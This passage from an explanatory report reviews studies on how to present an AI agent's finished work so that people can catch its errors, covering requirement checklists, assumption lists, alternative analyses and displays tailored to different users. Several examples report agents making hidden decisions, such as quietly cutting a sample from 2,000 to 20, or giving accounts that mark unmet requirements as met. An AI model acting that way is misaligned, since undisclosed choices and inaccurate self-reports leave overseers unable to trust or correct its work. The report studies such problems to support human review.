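| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| List of requirements | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with its own three tasks, so the list of requirements may have been paired with errors that were easier to spot. The numbers are also small enough that chance could have played a part. People's explanations of their decisions are more informative. Six of the 12 justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the agent's process was reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

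A flowchart makes this mistake easy because a sensible sequence of steps can still produce a wrong answer. A box labelled "Find youth price" looks the same whether the agent found the price or guessed it. A list of requirements prompts the reader to ask whether each condition holds. The list could also show what the agent had failed to find, and one participant ranked it first for that reason.

Some people felt lost with the list because it didn't show the order of events, and they went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the cited summary. Going back to the trace may be why the list took longer, and part of why people caught more errors with it.

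### Faster checking and false confidence

For the third study, the researchers put the requirements and assumptions next to the full trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant the answer was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants judged eight answers, half of which were wrong. They saw four with this design and four with the ordinary trace.

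| | Ordinary trace | New design | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The effect sizes are Hedges' g values. People caught errors 41.2 seconds faster with the new design, and their times typically varied by about 61.7 seconds. Dividing 41.2 by 61.7 gives 0.67, which a correction for the small sample reduces to 0.65. The minus sign means the time fell. By the usual convention, 0.65 is a medium effect, 0.85 is a large one, and 0.18 is below the threshold for a small one.

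The intervals are wide, so the time saving could be zero, and the rise in misplaced confidence is only just distinguishable from zero. The gain in accuracy is less encouraging than it looks, because the reported averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each design. The two extra correct judgments with the new design came from accepting right answers that people had rejected with the ordinary trace. With the new design, people caught errors sooner but were more confident in the 11 wrong answers they missed.

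This false confidence matters because someone who is unsure may look again or ask a colleague before acting. The ticks may have contributed to it. The researchers based the display on the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, participants saw a green tick. One participant said that the tick made the system seem "100% confident". Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

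The study may have underestimated the design's benefit. Participants could use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which probably reduced the difference in accuracy. Few people would make that effort in everyday life.

Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, found a similar pattern with a different display. In 96 runs by web agents, they judged that only about a quarter of the steps were needed to trace or verify the answer. The rest were mostly page loading, failed attempts and abandoned searches. The HANSEL system picks out the pages that matter and opens them as the agent left them, with the same filters and search terms, so the user can correct a wrong filter on the page itself.

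Fourteen people each checked eight answers and, for each, submitted the answer they thought was correct. Correct submissions took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 with ordinary source links. Accuracy was 82% with HANSEL and 75% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. When the agent was wrong, people got to the right answer 19 times out of 28 with HANSEL and 17 out of 28 without it. Their average confidence rose much more clearly, from 4.82 out of 7 without HANSEL to 6.05 with it. Some of this confidence was deserved, because the average includes the answers they got right. But Zhang and colleagues also saw people confirm that the agent had taken the expected steps without asking whether they were the right ones.

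Both designs saved time, and people liked them, but neither improved accuracy much. A company that tests such a display should therefore also measure how confident people are when they miss an error.

### When a flowchart helps

A more recent study provides better evidence for flowcharts. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that turns a finished run into a diagram of connected steps. Users can open any step to see its inputs and outputs. Twenty people judged runs from a chat window with a checklist and the final output, either with or without the diagram. They were right in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 7 of 23 without it.

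| What went wrong | Correct verdicts with chat only | With the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of articles went to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The run never made a separate list of non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent added old reviews along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent treated a fictional place as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The diagram helped most when the error changed the diagram's shape. One participant noticed that there were branches for two lists and "there should be a third branch". It helped less with the fictional place, because the connections between steps don't show whether a place exists. This probably explains much of the difference from the results for the Microsoft flowchart, where people had to find errors in the details of a single step. The Microsoft team also compared the flowchart with other summaries, all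 with the full trace available, while the diagram was compared with a chat window that gave people little besides the output.

Every run in this experiment contained an error, so anything that made people more suspicious would have improved their score, whether or not it helped them understand the run. A fairer test would include some correct runs.

How people used the information seems to have mattered at least as much as the diagram. Those who compared different sources, such as the instructions and the output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions. Those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10, and the two who looked only at the diagram were both wrong. People chose how to check, so the careful ones may have done better anyway. But a good display should probably make it easy to compare the request, the evidence and the result.

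### Showing the paths the agent didn't take

Users can check the result perfectly against their request and still miss a problem if the request left something out. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives an example much like the museum trip. A teacher asks an agent what aquarium tickets will cost for 50 children and six adults, confirms that the price matches the website and fits the budget, and tells the agent to buy. The request didn't say where the children lived, and the agent had assumed they all lived in the state, so the teacher has to pay a surcharge on arrival.

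The paper suggests showing users a few other paths the agent could reasonably have taken and where each would have led. The researchers tested this on two questions in data analysis, where sensible analysts can reach different results from the same data. One question was whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. Each question had nine defensible analyses, with results that ranged from negative to positive.

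Forty-eight people who knew some statistics first recorded the answer they expected. They then saw either one analysis or several, and recorded their belief again. When they saw only one, it was always the lowest or highest of the nine results. The researchers wanted to know how far a single extreme result would shift people's beliefs towards it.

They measured this with *weight of advice*, which is

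(final belief − first belief) ÷ (result shown − first belief)

Suppose a teacher expects a residential trip to cost £200 per pupil. The agent estimates £300, and the teacher settles on £270. The weight of advice is (270 − 200) ÷ (300 − 200), or 0.7. A weight of 0 means the teacher ignored the agent, and 1 means the teacher adopted its figure. When people saw several results, the researchers calculated the weight using the result each person had moved towards.

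Seeing alternatives lowered the weight of advice by about 0.28, an effect size of −0.63. In the example, that would reduce the weight from 0.7 to 0.42, and the teacher would settle on £242. People also ended up closer to the middle of the nine results (−0.38). Few would have thought of the alternatives themselves. When the researchers asked the 48 participants what they would try next, only six named a specific alternative model or variable.

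The benefit took time and effort. People spent about 138 seconds longer on the results. Their ratings of intrinsic load, which comes from the material itself, rose by 0.67 points on a scale from 1 to 9 (effect size 0.40). Their ratings of extraneous load, which comes from the presentation, rose by 0.41 points (effect size 0.31). The paper calls 0.40 a very large effect, but by the convention that the Microsoft studies used, it is between small and medium. Germane load rose by 0.18 points (effect size 0.17), which could be due to chance.

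The experiment shows that people rely less on an extreme result when they can see other results, but it can't show that they became more accurate, because these questions have no agreed right answer. It also tested close to the worst case, since an agent that happened to report the middle result would have misled people less.

### Three alternatives or nine

Half of those who saw alternatives saw all nine analyses, and the other half saw only the lowest, middle and highest. The table gives the effect sizes, with the change in time in seconds:

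| | Several analyses instead of one | Nine instead of three |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | −0.63 | −0.20 |
| Time spent | +138 seconds | +26 seconds |
| Intrinsic load | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Extraneous load | +0.31 | +0.08 |
| Germane load | +0.17 | −0.14 |

Going from three to nine may have reduced reliance a little further, but each group had only about 24 people, so every difference in the last column could be zero. Three is a sensible starting point because it seems to give most of the benefit with less to read.

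Showing only three alternatives saves reading time but may not save computing time, because the researchers needed all nine to know which gave the lowest and highest results. An agent that generates just three might get similar ones, and the user would then wrongly conclude that the choice hardly matters.

### Reviewing a run that lasted for hours

An agent's work is much harder to check after a long research run. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and engineers whose agents worked for periods from under half an hour to over 19 hours. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what the agent had decided and why.

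One user saw an agent drop promising hypotheses without giving a reason. Another discovered by accident that the agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000. A third found that a single faulty condition in the code had invalidated a whole experiment, but only because the result looked suspicious to an expert. A fourth confirmed that the agent had followed the plan, then found an error in how it had carried it out.

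All 12 interviewees said they gave their agents more work when they could see that the agents' decisions were relevant and productive, and less when they couldn't. One became less willing to delegate long tasks after being caught out by hidden decisions. Another said they followed the agent's top recommendation about 80% of the time when it set out its options with reasons. The interviews can't show whether that was well-placed trust or overreliance.

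The researchers then built Atlas, a workspace that draws the run as a tree with the research goal at the root. The branches show what the agent pursued, put off and ruled out, and why. Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs on their own research topics, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary chat with a file viewer. The average run took 84 minutes and produced 170 items, including papers, hypotheses and experiments.

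The chat contained the same abandoned branches as Atlas's tree, but people had trouble finding them in the text. Their median rating for how well they could see the agent's decisions was 6.0 out of 7 with Atlas and 3.8 with the chat. The median NASA-TLX workload score, here on a scale from 0 to 20, was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 with the chat. Eight people used the abandoned branches as a list of ideas they could return to.

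All of these measures are people's own ratings. Suh and colleagues didn't test whether anyone found more errors, and the earlier studies show that people can feel better informed without becoming more accurate. However, during a later week of free use, one participant gathered from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to get the intended data.

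### A procedure for checking finished work

These studies suggest an order for what to show after a run. The requirements come first, then the agent's assumptions, then a few alternatives where an assumption matters, with the full log on demand. No experiment has tested the whole sequence. For the school trip, it might look like this:

> **Trip booked for £683. Coach parking isn't confirmed.**
>
> What you asked for:
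> - Friday 11 June: yes (tickets, coach booking)
> - 30 pupils and 4 adults: yes (34 tickets, 49 seats)
> - Total of £750 or less: yes (receipts)
> - Letter to parents: drafted, not sent
>
> What I assumed: Pupils will bring packed lunches.
>
> Another option: A second coach firm has confirmed parking and charges £420, for a total of £708. You can cancel the first coach free of charge until Monday.
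>
> [Full log]

This is 80 words, or 20 seconds of reading. Each item in brackets would be a link to the evidence.

Requirements come first because a single unmet one can be enough to reject the result. The list misleads users if it marks a requirement as met when it isn't, as the green ticks sometimes did, so the software should check each requirement against the log instead of relying on the agent's account. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), people judged 100 runs by a personal assistant against an average of 26 criteria per run and marked roughly 30% of the criteria as unmet. A display that shows only ticks run after run is therefore probably marking some unmet requirements as met. Few people will read 26 lines, so any unmet or unconfirmed requirement should go at the top.

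The list of requirements can also be correct but incomplete. In the run that never made a list of non-fiction books, the agent followed its instructions, which mistakenly left that list out. Checking the run against requirements taken from those instructions would have missed the error. People also change their minds. One of the Microsoft participants got five of the six tuna recipes and decided that was probably good enough.

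A list of the agent's assumptions shows users how it filled some of the gaps in their request. As with Sidecar's cards, a short list may be incomplete, and two people in the third Microsoft study suspected this when they saw few or no assumptions. In a long list, users can miss an important assumption, such as "all the children live in the state", among minor ones like "the museum is open". The software could put the assumptions that would change the result most at the top and let users correct them there.

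Alternatives show how much an assumption matters. Reading them takes time, and the extra 138 seconds in the experiment would cost about 77p at £20 an hour. That is well worth it to avoid booking a coach that can't park, but not to check the wording of a letter. Alternatives don't reveal a mistake they all share, such as three coach quotes for the wrong Friday. They also let people pick whichever answer suits them, which two participants in the path-map experiment worried about. For purchases, the alternatives have to be quotes, because an agent shouldn't book two coaches to see which works out better.

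Users can catch the summary's mistakes by checking the log, but they may not open it, or may check only the easy parts. Links to the relevant lines should help, but software can pick the wrong lines. HANSEL missed about 14% of the pages that mattered. Both the Microsoft team and HANSEL's designers suggest making people examine specific evidence before they accept a result. For example, the display could ask the teacher to open the coach firm's last message and confirm whether it mentions parking. Neither team has tested this, and users would probably learn to click through it if the agent asked after every run.

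## Adjusting what is shown to different users

People can react very differently to the same display. When He and colleagues asked for comments on their simulated assistant, one participant liked how organised its step-by-step plans were, and another called them "far, far too detailed". A company could vary the amount of detail by user, but people's preferences may not match their needs. Someone who finds a plan too detailed might miss a mistake without it.

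### Technical skill and knowledge of the task

Some of the early adopters whom Naik and colleagues interviewed thought developers should see an agent's inner workings and other users a summary. This split makes sense for debugging, but technical training doesn't stop people from being misled. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024; XAI means explainable AI) compared how people with and without a background in AI responded to several kinds of explanation. Both groups put unwarranted faith in numbers, so a label such as "94% confident" needs as much care in a developer's display as in a teacher's. Both also found value in the explanations beyond what the designers had intended, according to Hecate He (2021), who summarised an earlier version of the paper for the news site Synced.

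Differences among ordinary users may be smaller than designers expect. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) asked 149 people from an online panel to check comments that an AI had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The display highlighted the words that most influenced each label. Experience with AI didn't predict people's engagement with the explanations, trust in the system or understanding of it. Of the eight characteristics tested, only age and openness to new experiences were reliably related to actual understanding. Someone 30 years older than another participant would score nearly two points lower out of 15 on understanding. Probably few of the participants were AI specialists, so the study can't rule out a large difference between specialists and everyone else.

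Knowledge of the task may matter more, though it can call for either more explanation or less. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) summarise two studies in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*. In one, Schaffer and colleagues found that explanations of an AI's suggestions in a decision game helped only people who weren't very good at the game. In the other, M. Kim and colleagues wrote a short and a detailed explanation for a simulated system that helps patients and clinicians manage a speech impairment. Patients preferred the short one and clinicians the detailed one.

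The first study measured who benefited and the second measured what people preferred, so both findings could be true. Experts may be the most interested in the details even though they least need a basic explanation. A school secretary who books trips every month doesn't need a definition of a standard fare, but may want to read the coach firm's cancellation terms.

### People who enjoy effortful thinking

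*Need for cognition* is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Psychologists measure it with a questionnaire, and the score seems an obvious way to predict who will read an explanation.

In *Toward Personalized XAI*, Conati, Barral and colleagues (2021) tested explanations in a program that teaches students to solve problems with several constraints. Some students could open up to six pages on why and how the program had chosen each hint it gave them. The analysis covered 30 students with access to these pages and 17 without. Among those with access, students lower in need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking) spent less time looking at the explanations.

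The explanations made almost no difference to learning overall. Students who opened them achieved 49% of their possible improvement between two tests, compared with 45% for students without access. However, less conscientious students tended to learn more with explanations, while more conscientious ones tended to learn less. This result needs confirmation because the researchers tested 11 traits and abilities, and even if none of them mattered, there would be a roughly 43% chance of at least one appearing to matter. Explanations also made the hints more confusing for weaker readers and less confusing for stronger ones, which is plausible because the pages contained a lot of text.

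Bahel and colleagues then recruited students who scored low on both need for cognition and conscientiousness. One group had to click a button to see an explanation. For the other group, the first page of the explanation opened automatically beside the hint.

| | Click to open | First page opens automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 16 | 20 |
| Went beyond the first page | 3 | 14 |
| Average time looking at explanations, per hint | 6.6 seconds | 34.1 seconds |
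| Share of possible improvement achieved | 20% | 70% |

Nine of the 16 students who had to click a button to see an explanation never did. Four of them saw no need for an explanation, three hadn't noticed the button, and two didn't want to be distracted. Designers should worry about these users because they might have benefited from seeing more.

The gap in learning is surprisingly large for a difference of less than half a minute per hint. The students who had to click also learned much less than the students in the earlier experiment who had no explanations, although the researchers hadn't selected the earlier group for low scores. Something besides the explanations may have contributed to the gap. Because everyone in the second experiment scored low on both traits, it can't show that a personalised display works better than opening the first page for everybody.

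Opening the page automatically also worked less well with repetition. Students typically looked at it for 5 to 40 seconds each of the first three times, but for 5 seconds or less by the fourth. If they closed the explanation within 27 seconds, a message encouraged them to stay. Seven of the ten students who saw this message dismissed it. Four of those seven had already spent more than 27 seconds on an earlier explanation and probably had little left to read.

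### Making people think before they accept an answer

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think about an AI's suggestions rather than relying on them to read explanations. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a good replacement for it. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time suggested answers. Some designs showed its suggestion with an explanation. Others encouraged people to form their own view first, for example by making them wait for the suggestion.

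The researchers then split participants into halves with high and low need for cognition. This is what happened when the AI was wrong:

| | High: explanation | High: made to think | Low: explanation | Low: made to think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Also chose the best replacement | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |

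Buçinca and colleagues worried that these designs mainly help people who already enjoy thinking. The second row is consistent with that concern, but the difference between gains of nine and three points could be due to chance. In the first row, the two halves gained almost equally. People with a high need for cognition were also more likely to follow the AI to the wrong ingredient, while the others more often made mistakes of their own. Designers therefore can't assume that people who enjoy thinking will check an agent's work.

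People with a high need for cognition trusted and liked the AI less when the design made them think, while the ratings of people with a low need for cognition hardly changed. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the second group might accept stricter designs. Neither group did well compared with people who worked without the AI, who found the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions.

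### Users who listen to the display

Some users need the same facts in a different form. *Morae* (2025) tested an agent for blind and low-vision people that gives audio feedback at each step and confirms when a task is complete. Participants rated their awareness of the agent's actions at 6.2 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for OpenAI's Operator and 3.5 for another browser agent, TaxyAI. The gaps were wider for awareness of results, which they rated at 6.4, 4.6 and 2.6 respectively. The agents differed in other ways, so the audio may not explain all of the difference in ratings. One participant wanted to customise the audio, and another suggested adding vibration.

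A sighted teacher can glance at the title of an approval request and skip to the buttons. Someone using a screen reader, which reads the display aloud, usually hears it in order, so a refund warning at the end comes late. A green tick or a faded colour also needs accompanying text. Moving the warning earlier and adding text barely inconvenience other users, so a designer can often build both changes into the standard display.

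### What changes with experience

After trying the in-car assistant, the people Kirmayr and colleagues interviewed wanted a lot of detail at first and less once it had proved reliable. "With more trust, it can say less," one said. Others wanted it to keep recurring tasks short and remember their earlier answers. They implied that the detail should return if the assistant gave them reason to doubt it. They also wanted more detail for new, ambiguous or important tasks, such as sending an email, than for choosing a McDonald's.

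These were predictions, because each person had used the assistant for only one session. Participants who already knew language models well gained more trust from the updates than the others did, which is a reason not to assume that people familiar with AI need fewer updates.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides data on what Claude Code users do over time. It defines a *turn* as the period between the agent starting work and stopping, which typically lasts about 45 seconds.

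| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no manual approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | Around 9% |

Anthropic infers that new users approve actions one by one, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. Users' reasons for interrupting fit this account. By Claude's classification, they interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in another 17%.

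However, people might interrupt more without paying more attention. Someone asked to approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but someone who has turned off approval requests has to interrupt. The rise is also modest. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says in a heading that experienced users don't intervene "much more often". Anthropic's figures can't show whether people interrupted at the right moments, or whether the same people both approved automatically and interrupted.

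The experienced users were unusual, too. The data on automatic approval cover people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of the February report had averaged about five a day. Claude Code then asked for manual approval by default, so some may simply have changed the settings to suit their preferences. Now that Anthropic has made the automatic check the default on several plans, many new users start with few approval requests, regardless of their experience with the agent.

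### Why trust shouldn't control the amount of detail

The in-car interviewees asked to be shown less as their trust grew, but this could remove information from the people most likely to accept a mistake. In Buçinca's experiment, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept its suggestion of a wrong ingredient. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least.

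Kirmayr and colleagues propose using the agent's demonstrated reliability instead, which is a better basis for deciding what to show. But an agent needs a very long good record to justify hiding a serious risk. If it has made 40 bookings without a problem, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 7%, or one booking in 14. The record also covers only the kind of work the agent has done, so 40 museum bookings are little evidence of how well it would handle a first trip abroad.

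The record may also include problems that the user never noticed. Software usually counts a booking as successful if the user approves it and doesn't complain. A secretary who never had to cancel a trip wouldn't have discovered that the agent kept buying non-refundable tickets.

### How much detail, and about what

A control that offers only "more" or "less" suits everyone only if they all want the same kind of detail. Users can differ in the *level* of detail they want (how much) and in the *layer* (which part of the work it covers). The designer in the Sidecar experiment who wanted to know where the agent had got its spacing and fonts, and didn't care about the algorithm, wanted a different layer. Moving a slider to "more" would probably have added several paragraphs about the algorithm.

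The programmers who missed Claude Code's file names likewise wanted one short fact in view, not more of everything.

In the experiment by Conati and colleagues, about two-thirds of the explanation pages that students opened were the first two pages on why they had received a hint. Nobody opened the page on how the program had ranked the hints, so adding detail there would not have helped these students. That page was harder to reach, which may partly explain why nobody opened it.

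The form of an explanation can also matter. Bahel and colleagues describe work by Millecamp and colleagues on explanations for song recommendations. People with little musical knowledge preferred text alone, while people who were less open to new experiences preferred a version with graphs. These findings only concern preferences, and choosing a song is a much less serious decision than paying for a trip.

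### Four ways to fit the display to the user

The simplest method is to give everyone the same default. Developers can test it thoroughly, and a colleague helping the teacher will know what the teacher saw. The small differences that Nimmo and colleagues found support starting with this method. A single default goes wrong when the designer has the wrong user in mind. The teacher may see brackets and arguments meant for programmers, or programmers may lose their file names because the display was designed for the teacher.

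The second method is to show details on demand, which designers call *progressive disclosure* when the software reveals them in stages. The tutoring program showed a hint, then a page on the reason for it, then further pages. Only 7 of the 16 students who had to click reached the first stage, and 3 went further. The two who spent the longest on the later pages still learned very little. The method works well for definitions and logs, but it fails when users need the hidden detail to know that there is a problem. For example, a teacher who doesn't know that standard tickets are non-refundable has no reason to open "fare details".

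Settings let users choose what they see, and many of the in-car interviewees wanted at least a mute button. But users may forget a setting they chose earlier. A teacher who mutes the agent during a staff meeting could miss a message about coach parking the next day. People also tend to choose what they like, and Buçinca's participants preferred designs with which they caught fewer errors. Settings are safer when users can set them by layer ("tell me about transport") and when muting lasts only until the run ends.

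The fourth method is to have software infer users' needs from their behavior. Salerno and colleagues describe a system called Hedwig, which learns from developers' decisions and feedback when a coding agent should ask for their input. Users don't have to fill in a settings page or take a personality test, and the system can adapt as they change. But a quick approval doesn't show whether someone is an expert or just tired. People also don't always supervise most closely where it matters most. On Anthropic's API, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex, partly because long tasks have too many steps to approve one by one.

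Software that infers what users want to see can also reinforce its own mistakes. If a teacher skips an explanation, the software hides it. The teacher then makes fewer corrections, and the software counts this as evidence that the agent is doing well and hides more. Bahel and colleagues suggest that their program could stop opening explanations automatically when a student's attention falls. That might spare students who have understood the explanation, but it would also hide it from those who have given up on it.

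A reasonable compromise is to start with one default, put definitions and logs behind a click, and let users choose which layers to see. The software can suggest a change, such as "You've skipped the last ten progress updates. Turn them off?", and leave the decision to the user. None of these methods should be able to remove a warning about a costly or irreversible action.

### Three users of the school-trip agent

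Suppose three people at the school each use the agent to book the same museum trip. The teacher has never used the agent and likes short messages. The secretary has booked 40 trips with it. The IT technician, who is taking the coding club to the museum, understands tool calls but has never organised a trip.

| | Teacher | Secretary | Technician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Four steps in plain language | Only what differs from the last trip | Four steps, with the tools the agent will use |
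| Updates | Prices, times and the draft letter | Only unexpected results | The teacher's updates, plus any failed tool calls |
| Ticket type | "Standard (no refunds or changes)" | "Standard, no refunds" | "Standard (no refunds or changes)" |
| Coach | Price, seats and parking | Price, seats, parking and cancellation terms | Price, seats and parking |
| Log | Behind a link | Behind a link | Open beside the updates |

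The technician sees more about the software than the teacher does, but needs just as much help with the fare. A single slider from "beginner" to "expert" would have set the wrong level of detail for either the software or the fare. The secretary's display should return to the fuller version for the school's first trip abroad, because most of what the secretary knows about museum bookings won't apply.

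Before the agent pays, all three users get the payment request for the £288 tickets, with the refund rule in its title and the refundable alternative below. They also see that the coach firm hasn't confirmed parking, and they can all open the full log. A user who has muted the updates still gets the payment request, and the teacher, who prefers short messages, gets a brief version of it.

Once the default is short, hiding more of it saves very little. The three updates, the full approval request and the final summary for this trip total 178 words, which take about 45 seconds to read. Removing all the updates would save the secretary 7 seconds. Removing the sentence "If you cancel, the school loses £288" from the full request would save about 2 seconds, worth roughly a penny at £20 an hour. Over 26,000 bookings, that saving would add up to about £288, so a single avoidable loss of that size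 would offset all of it.
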